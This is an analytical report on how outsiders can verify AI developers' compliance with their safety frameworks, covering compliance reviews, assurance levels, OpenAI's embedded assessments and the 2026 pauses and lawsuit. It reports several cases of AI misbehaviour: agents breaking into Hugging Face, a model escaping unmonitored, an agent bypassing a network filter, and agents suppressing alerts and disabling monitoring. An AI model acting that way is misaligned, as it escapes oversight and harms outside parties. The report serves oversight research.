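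Random selection has drawbacks too. The developer has to keep good records of all 50 tasks, and the tracker will see more of the developer's secrets over time. Readers also can't follow a single task from one year to the next, because the sample keeps changing. The tracker could instead check a few important tasks every time and draw the rest at random.

Gaming sometimes leaves a pattern. The Gujarat auditors reported so many readings just below the limit that their gaming became apparent. A tracker could look for a similar pattern in AI milestones, such as an unusual number completed on the last possible day. It would need a long record, because with only ten milestones from each developer, such a cluster could easily be a coincidence.

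## How much access a check of a safety framework needs

A tracker can choose safety tasks at random only if the developer shows it the whole list. To recognise a neglected task, it needs to read the records or question the people who did the work. Proposals for how much access a developer should give range from a few interviews with executives to teams of outsiders who work inside the company for months.

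### Six decisions in a compliance review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how a developer could voluntarily hire an outsider to check whether it follows its own framework. The paper leaves the question of whether the framework is adequate to other reviews. The developer has to make six decisions, and the paper suggests three options for each.

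| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the review | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What the reviewer sees | Structural information | Structural and procedural information, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical information |
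| How the reviewer judges compliance | By the framework's own wording | By a short list of controls | By a detailed list of controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The public gets the overall result, and selected outsiders get a summary | The public gets a summary, and selected outsiders get detailed results |
| What the developer does if it fails | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
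| When reviews happen | Whenever the developer likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues favour the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) for their long experience of compliance work and of keeping clients' secrets, though they rate the firms' knowledge of advanced AI as low. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews in 2025, so the more ambitious version of the review pairs the two kinds of firm.

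The choice of information matters most. Suppose a framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release, and a team skipped the test in March to meet a launch date. Each kind of information would give the reviewer a different chance of finding out:

- Structural information describes how the company means to govern itself, in organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives and signed statements by managers. It would show who was responsible for the test, and perhaps a manager's statement that it took place.
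- Procedural information, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how the company carries out its policies. The reviewer might notice that someone approved the release without a test report.
- Operational information comes from watching and questioning the staff. An engineer might mention that there wasn't time for the test.
- Technical information includes test results and computer logs. The logs could show that nobody ran the test.

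A reviewer also needs to know what counts as compliance. The controls in the table are specific safeguards or routine checks, like those in a SOC report. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, a developer promises to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. The developer could turn this promise into five controls, including naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing its threat models every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

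A list of controls is much easier to check than the original promise. But if the developer writes the list, as Facebook did for its privacy assessments, the reviewer should first check whether it covers everything the framework promises.

Even the comprehensive version leaves out the strictest options that Homewood and colleagues considered. The developer wouldn't have to publish a detailed report, and it could go ahead with a release while violating its framework outside the key areas. Homewood and colleagues believe leading developers could already manage the minimalist or the more ambitious version for a first review. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

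### What a reader learns from the minimalist version

In a minimalist review, accountants read the organisation chart and board minutes, interview some executives and compare what they learn with the framework. This is like a food inspector reading a restaurant's allergy policy and talking to the owner without entering the kitchen. After the review, the developer announces that it took place and decides for itself whether to disclose the result.

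Such a review could catch a developer that had never appointed the safety committee its framework describes, but it would probably miss a skipped test. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural information alone may not reveal gaps between policy and practice, and that a bare announcement gives outsiders little assurance.

Without specific criteria, two honest reviewers could reach different results from the same evidence. One might accept a single email to an outside biologist as "external expert input", while the other expects a written assessment. Readers who learn only that a review took place can't tell which standard the reviewer used.

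What outsiders can infer from a developer's review depends partly on what other developers publish. Suppose 100 developers commission a light review, and 80 of them follow their frameworks. The reviewers pass 76 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20. If no developer publishes its result, an outsider who learns that one of them had a review should still put the chance that it complies at 80%.

Now suppose that nine in ten of the developers that passed publish their results, while all those that failed announce only that a review took place. That leaves 19 developers with bare announcements, nine that passed and ten that failed. Only about 12 of the 19, or roughly 60%, comply. A reader should therefore become suspicious of a bare announcement once developers normally publish good results.

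The announcement is even weaker if the developer can choose when to commission the review, because it can wait until it expects to pass. Nobody outside the company would know how long it had waited.

The review may still be useful inside the company. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and the board might learn something managers had not told it. The easiest way to make the review more useful to the public would be to publish the result with two sentences on what the reviewer saw and which period the review covered. That would reveal almost nothing to a rival.

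### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues ask what an auditor would need to be confident. They argue that publishing more information can't be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and others mean little to non-experts. Public documents also rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit supports.

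| Level | What the auditor relies on | Can the auditor rule out serious deception? | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, mainly about a particular system | No | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More private information and fewer company statements, with a wider look at the company's risks | No | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
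| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and evidence from across the company | No | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions, and evidence from across the company | Yes | Not yet feasible |

A pass at AAL-1 means roughly that what the company showed the auditor was in order. The auditor may have tested a model thoroughly and still not know whether the company uses a more dangerous one internally. At AAL-2, the auditor checks more of the company's claims against other evidence, but a company determined to deceive the auditor might still succeed.

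At these levels, auditors would compare a developer's practices with the law and industry best practice as well as with its own framework, so a developer could follow its framework and still do badly. This would help address inadequate frameworks, but the audit report should give one verdict on whether the developer followed its framework and another on how it did against the other standards, so that readers know which test it failed.

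Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid. A model or its safeguards can change within days of an audit, so even a correct finding may soon be out of date. They suggest examining slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing software automatically.

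### The developers' case for less access

The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, argued for narrower checks in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper says outsiders can confirm a developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. It recommends that the developer give them appropriate access but only "the minimum information necessary".

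The reasons for limiting a check are mostly practical. Few organisations can do checks securely, their methods differ so much that results are hard to compare, and repeating a large set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests matching the depth of a check to the risk. Confirming a few results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might need independent tests as well.

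Access is also a serious security concern, because every outsider who has it could leak something or lose a laptop. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend recording which files a reviewer opens, keeping sensitive documents in supervised rooms and giving each reviewer only part of the material.

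Minimum access makes sense when everyone knows the question in advance. To repeat a test that a model barely passed, an assessor needs the model, the prompts and the scoring rules, but doesn't need to read the staff's messages. The case for minimum access is much weaker when checking compliance. A reviewer looking for a skipped test doesn't know beforehand which email or engineer will reveal it, and the developer has no incentive to suggest one.

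The Forum's report doesn't cover regulatory compliance or wider auditing, so it doesn't claim that narrow access would be enough to check those. It also acknowledges that documents describe how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

That limit applies to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances, and one factor is whether the company has significantly redacted the public version. This is a sensible trigger, because readers can't judge reasoning they can't see. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk. Such a reviewer can say whether the hidden evidence supports the company's argument. But the company wrote the report, so a review of it is weak evidence about anything the company left out.

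### OpenAI's four agreements

Embedded assessors could find such omissions because they work where the evidence is. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

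On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with access only for agreed questions, models and periods |
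| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and correct unwanted behaviour | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results | One training run, with a second assessment still under negotiation |
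| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, and no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The assessors will see much more than the public does. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is offering access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), depending on what each assessor needs. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, design its own experiments and look for failures that OpenAI's monitoring missed.

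Apollo's task shows how far the access goes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things it will investigate:

1. whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control
2. whether tests can provoke models into doing so
3. whether models have done so while OpenAI's staff were using them
4. whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

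For the first question, OpenAI will provide training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo can also run its own tests on the checkpoints. An outsider with access only to the finished model could examine the second question but would have little evidence on the others.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad. Apollo can't easily check that promise, since judging whether a withheld file was really a security risk would usually mean reading it.

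None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, as thezvi points out. Their findings could still expose a breach. For example, if METR found misbehaviour that OpenAI had publicly said its monitors would catch, that would count against the company's claims. But nobody has the job of checking each promise in the framework. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord.

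### What the assessors may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three questions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It also has the right to describe the limits of its access, which it calls "meta-transparency".

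This is an improvement on an earlier pilot. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

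Conversations with staff come under a separate rule, which relies on company attestation, a formal statement by the developer that a fact is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in May. Apollo can publish this in two ways:

- It finds independent evidence, such as a log that shows the gap.
- It asks OpenAI for an attestation, and OpenAI confirms the fact.

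If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. It can't publish what the engineer said.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a careless remark at lunch shouldn't become a published finding. It also differs from the reliance on managers' statements that the FTC restricted at Facebook, because Apollo can do its own tests and needs an attestation only for facts it learned in conversation and can't establish otherwise.

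But some breaches leave little evidence except people's memories. If a manager told a team not to write down a worrying result, there may be no log to find, and OpenAI would decide whether readers heard about it. Readers would at least see if OpenAI refused to give an attestation. A single refusal could have many explanations, though, so readers would learn more if Apollo published how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused.

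### Employee-like access

An assessor who has to request each document must already know what to ask for, whereas an employee investigating a decision can search old messages, ask a colleague in another team and follow up whatever sounds odd. In the arms inspectors' terms, the assessor can check whether the information received is correct but will struggle to find out whether it is complete.

OpenAI's terms are much closer to the assessor's position than to the employee's. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four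 assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

The list of approved staff is probably the most serious of these restrictions. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees already withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements. They suggest private interviews and anonymous surveys. Engineers have good reason not to talk to a reviewer if they know OpenAI will hear about the conversation first.

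The AI Evaluator Forum's public letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) provides a standard for comparison. More than 100 people signed it in September, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce.

| Minimum condition in the letter | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
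| The company embeds several organisations with different expertise | Four organisations, each with its own subject |
| Evaluators can publish methods, findings and terms of access, subject to narrow, time-limited redactions | Apollo can explain its limits, but Transluce can't publish results on internal models |
| The company can't retaliate, and funding is safe even after a bad finding | The protocols include a procedure for disputes |
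| Access matches that of highly privileged staff, including private conversations | Selected models and records, approved staff and no Slack |

OpenAI meets the second condition but fails the last. However, the four organisations each examine a different subject, so they provide little check on one another. If Apollo overlooks something in the training records, Transluce probably won't find it.

The letter also says evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. This may matter as much as publication for a compliance check, since a board can act on a finding that the public will never see.

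Time is another limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even an employee's login would have been of limited use to three people with six days. Apollo's six people have four months, a substantial improvement.

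### The objections and OpenAI's reply

The harshest critics include three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. thezvi reports that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, and he takes no position on whether the firings were justified. All three argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

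These researchers have a grievance against their former employer, but they also know how its outside reviews work. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, says he watched outside auditors in his last week there negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. The published terms are consistent with his account.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and that it offers different assessors different terms. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company has to vet anyone it shows its source code, and Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting reviewers much as a company vets new employees. OpenAI would reassure outsiders more if it had to give a reason for each rejection and the assessor could publish the number of rejections.

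Researchers at Nightingale said the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That seems likely for at least one of Apollo's questions, whether any model has tried to undermine its developers during internal use. One clear example would be enough to show that a model has, but to conclude that none has, Apollo would need to know about all internal use, and its access covers only agreed models and periods.

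OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims.

That is a fair defence of the pilot. Nobody forced OpenAI to run it in this form, and it gives competent outsiders evidence they couldn't otherwise get. But the defence doesn't answer the complaint that Altman promised something else. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR wanted to survey misalignment broadly, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

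Anthropic said in October that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's, which would be closer to the September pledge. Google DeepMind's double-blind trial in August protected both sides' secrets during a test, but an evaluator would need to look around the company to discover that it had skipped a test.

OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would receive information on how test results influence decisions to release models. Of everything OpenAI has announced, this comes closest to checking whether the company acts on its safety tests as its framework says it will.

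## Which parts of a safety framework a light check can verify

A light check relies on public evidence, or on a few internal records that a monitor reads in confidence. The argument that such a check can show whether a developer follows its safety framework has four premises:

1. A reader can tell from the framework what the developer has to do.
2. Doing it leaves evidence.
3. A tracker can get that evidence without seeing the developer's internal plans.
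4. If the evidence is in order, the developer has complied.

All four hold for a promise to publish a report by July 1, because anyone can see whether the report is on the developer's website. For most other promises, at least one of the four is doubtful.

### Where the argument fails

Many clauses are too vague for a reader to know what the developer has to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but a reader can't tell how much risk may remain. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders have the final say. OpenAI would therefore clearly break its promise only if its leaders released a model that they themselves considered too dangerous.

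Most safety work leaves evidence, such as test results, emails and invoices, but refraining from an action leaves much less. If a developer promises not to train a dangerous model, a tracker can confirm that it kept the promise only from records of everything it did train. The tracker then faces the same problem as arms inspectors, who must establish that a declaration is complete. Judgement also leaves poor evidence, because a committee that argued about a release for three hours and one that approved it in five minutes may both record only that it was approved.

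Trackers can verify more than one might expect without seeing a developer's plans, because records of finished work seldom reveal much about those plans. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Pachocki gave this account in August, after the breach. Outsiders could have learned in June whether OpenAI was monitoring the model, and the answer would have told rivals nothing about its next product, but nobody outside the company had the right to ask.

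Even good evidence may cover only part of a promise. If a developer publishes test reports for all five models it released this year, the reports don't show whether its staff have been using a sixth, untested model. Similarly, if a tracker can check only eight of a framework's 20 clauses, eight passes don't show that the developer kept the other 12.

### What each kind of checker could establish

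The table applies these tests to actual clauses. The Anthropic clauses come from its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The OpenAI clauses come from the April 2025 version of its framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, and the Google DeepMind clauses from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A deep audit here means months of work with wide access to records, computer systems and staff.

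| Type of clause | What the developer undertakes | Public-evidence tracker | Confidential monitor with limited access | Deep audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and grades its own goals | Whether the reports and grades appeared | Whether the redactions are reasonable | Whether the reports omit anything important |
| Process | Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has crossed one of its thresholds | Only what the company publishes about the review | Whether a safety case existed before the release | Whether the evidence supports the safety case |
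| Triggered safeguards | OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks | Which level OpenAI announced and which safeguards it described | Whether those safeguards were running on release day | Whether the level was right and the safeguards work |
| Triggered safeguards | OpenAI has safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model | Almost nothing | Whether safeguards covered the training runs it saw | Whether they covered every run |
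| Security | Anthropic completes security improvements across the company by July 1, 2027 | Whether Anthropic reports that it did | Whether the listed measures exist | How well they withstand an attack |
| Internal use | Anthropic keeps central records of all its critical AI development | Whether Anthropic reports that it does | Whether the records exist and are up to date | Probably whether anything important is missing |
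| Internal use | Google DeepMind extends its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses | Only what the company publishes | Whether a review preceded the uses it saw | Whether other uses needed a review |
| Governance | OpenAI's advisory group reviews safeguards before its leaders decide | Whether OpenAI describes such a group | Whether a dated recommendation preceded the decision | Whether the leaders had all the facts |
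| Governance | Anthropic's staff can report breaches internally | Whether the policy describes a channel | Whether the channel works and how many reports it received | Whether staff trust it enough to use it |

A monitor with limited access can often confirm that something existed and that it came before something else, using little more than two dated documents. This check would catch a developer that wrote its safety case after the release, but it wouldn't show whether the safety case was any good.

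Limited access helps most where outsiders can't settle even a simple fact. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts might be partly right if, for example, some members had moved elsewhere but kept their old duties. A monitor could settle this in a day with two staff lists and a few interviews, then publish how many people did the work before and after July.

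Safeguards on internal use are harder to verify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company contains models in isolated environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them. Customers don't use these models, so they can't notice a missing safeguard. An outsider may find out only if a model damages something outside the company.

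### A threshold that the developer judges for itself

Clauses that depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold are the hardest to check, because the developer chooses the test, runs it and interprets the result. A monitor could read the complete test report and still be misled about the model, even if nobody had lied.

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can solve 60% of a set of hacking problems, and it has a 20% chance of solving each problem on a given attempt. Testers who allow one attempt per problem will record a score of about 20%, though a real attacker would probably try more than once. Testers who allow ten will record about 89%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. So the number of attempts determines whether the model scores well below the threshold or well above it.

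A claim that a model has crossed a threshold deserves more trust than a claim that it hasn't. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcement may have been good publicity, but it also obliged OpenAI to provide stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. That decision saved Anthropic work, so readers have more reason to want a second opinion on it.

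Even an honest announcement doesn't establish when the model crossed the threshold. On August 7 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it then extended its monitoring requirement to all of Astra's work with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If Astra had become that capable in July, OpenAI may have unknowingly broken its promise of safeguards during development for several weeks. A test can show what a model can do that day, but not when it became able to do it. An auditor could investigate this by running the same test on copies of the model saved earlier in training, but no light check would include that step.

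A light check becomes more useful if the developer settles the method in advance. The developer could seal the test, the number of attempts and the passing score before it has a model to test, then publish how far below the threshold the model scored. A second team could repeat any test where the model came close to the threshold.

The framework could also require safeguards unless the developer has good evidence that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI has sometimes acted this way. When it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Under such a rule, a monitor could ask to see either the safeguards or the evidence. It would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, but it could catch a developer that had neither.

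### Could anyone confirm the pauses of 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had stopped or postponed some work for safety reasons. These announcements are a good test for trackers because they concern specific actions at specific times, and a company gets credit for them immediately.

| Announced step | What supports it in public | Evidence that would probably be enough |
|---|---|---|
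| OpenAI, August: two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | OpenAI's account, and a White House official's confirmation that OpenAI gave notice of a delayed release | A list of the affected runs, the cluster's job logs, and hashes of the models before and after |
| OpenAI, September: pause of remaining training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models | OpenAI's account | A list of the models, a definition of tool use, and access logs |
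| Anthropic, August: pause of higher-risk training environments | Anthropic's account | A list of the environments with the reason for each choice, and training logs |
| Anthropic, May: transfer of staff and money to security work | Anthropic's account | Staff numbers and budgets by team before and after, and a few private interviews |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early results on Astra. The company said in its August statement that it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and tests.

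In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. This statement is independent of OpenAI, but it is evidence only that OpenAI gave notice, not that anyone stopped a training run.

Measuring the electricity use of OpenAI's data centres wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the company continued its smaller-scale training and could have used the idle chips for other work. A tracker would need to look at the training runs themselves. Training changes a model's weights, so if a copy saved on the first day of the pause has the same hash as the current version on the last day, that version didn't change in between. The developer could still have trained another copy on other machines, so the tracker also needs logs of all the jobs on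 the cluster. These checks would take an outsider on site perhaps a few days, and the published result could be a single sentence.

Some of the rules OpenAI introduced that month would be easier to check than the pause. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. A monitor could choose 50 alerts at random and report how many times staff met their deadline. This would reveal almost nothing to rivals, but it would miss any misbehaviour that didn't raise an alert. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so the log could be missing the most important cases.

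The September pause was broader and harder to define. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the pause to an agent that got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot on September 20. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it was defining tool use "broadly" and would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A broad definition is good for safety, but a monitor would need to read it to decide whether a particular job broke the pause. The monitor also couldn't judge whether OpenAI had resumed too early, because the condition for resuming was the company's own confidence.

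Anthropic wrote in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic decides which ones are higher-risk, so a tracker could confirm that certain environments were idle without knowing whether the most dangerous ones were among them. The company also halted external cyber evaluations. If any outside firms took part in those, a tracker could ask them to confirm that the work stopped.

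In May, Anthropic gave the transfer of staff to security as its reason for postponing its secure research environment. Staff lists would show whether people changed teams, but someone can join a security team and keep working on a product. Ten private interviews would probably reveal this if it were common. Even then, a tracker could establish only that the transfer took place, not that it did more good than the postponed project would have.

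A compliance check can't show which company responded better. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders couldn't check whether the safeguards were followed, and a compliance check can't establish whether they would be adequate.

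### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A tracker can allege a specific violation using only public evidence, as The Midas Project did in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI released as High in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. It alleged that OpenAI released the model without them and so also broke its legal duty under California's SB 53 to follow the framework.

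OpenAI rejected this, telling Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", though it also called the framework's wording ambiguous. In its published safety report on the model, OpenAI had written that it was activating the safeguards "associated" with the High level. Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI treated the model as High and that this required some safeguards, but disagree about which ones.

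The Midas Project raised this question using only the framework and OpenAI's report on the model, and Fortune covered the allegation within a week of the release. Auditors are unlikely to work that fast. But a public-evidence tracker can't settle the dispute, and more access would help less than usual, because an auditor could find out which safeguards were running on release day and still not know which ones the clause required.

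The most useful record would be a note written before the release showing how the Safety Advisory Group understood the clause. If the group had read it as The Midas Project did and OpenAI released the model anyway, the allegation would be very strong. If the group had always read the clause more narrowly, OpenAI probably acted in good faith. Good faith might not be a complete defence, because SB 53's good-faith exemption doesn't cover the duty to comply.

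A developer shouldn't benefit from its own unclear drafting, and courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A tracker could publish a verdict for each reading of the clause: a breach if it covers misalignment safeguards for every High model, no breach if it doesn't. The tracker could then ask OpenAI to fix the wording before its next release, as Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research.

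In OpenAI's defense, it had chosen the High level as a precaution, and a developer that risks a legal claim each time it takes that precaution may be slower to take it again. But the classification protects the public only through the safeguards that come with it, so this concern is a reason to write the clause clearly rather than ignore it.

The attorney general can enforce the law with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The attorney general may also be able to get the advisory group's notes, which a tracker can't demand.

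The Midas Project also claims to have found a "consistent pattern" of companies putting model releases ahead of their safety commitments when the two conflict. Because it looks for changes and violations, its collection is a good source of cases to investigate but not a fair sample for estimating how often companies keep their promises.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500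 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

These are allegations that no court had ruled on when the state filed the suit. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it and would keep working with the attorney general.

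| Claim | How it became known | Status when the state sued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face told OpenAI, and OpenAI announced it on July 21 | OpenAI accepts it |
| OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped | Pachocki told reporters in August | OpenAI accepts it |
| OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general's office | The state's account of what OpenAI admitted |
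| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack | The complaint | Allegation |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | The complaint | Allegation |
| OpenAI refused to give investigators full details of the incidents | The complaint | Allegation, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

The most important public facts came from a victim and from OpenAI itself after the attack, not from a tracker comparing OpenAI's conduct with its framework. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Company attestation can't reveal a failure the company doesn't know about, so a monitor who had asked OpenAI in early July whether all its agents were contained might have received an honest but wrong yes.

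If the monitor had instead asked for a list of all the models running in research and a list of those under monitoring, it might have seen before the attack that some were missing from the second list. It wouldn't have needed to understand how the models worked or see any plans for future ones, but someone would have had to think to ask for both lists.

Legal powers can add to what a company chooses to disclose. On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for disclosing model misalignment, along with six incident reports (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). One incident took place in October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative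 Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and by mid-November the state had an admission of more than 80 cases.

The gap between six and 80 shows how little a tracker can conclude from a handful of voluntary reports. It doesn't prove that OpenAI hid 74 serious incidents, because OpenAI had disclosed some others separately, many of the 80 may have been trivial, and the two counts may use different definitions. IBTimes UK also points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

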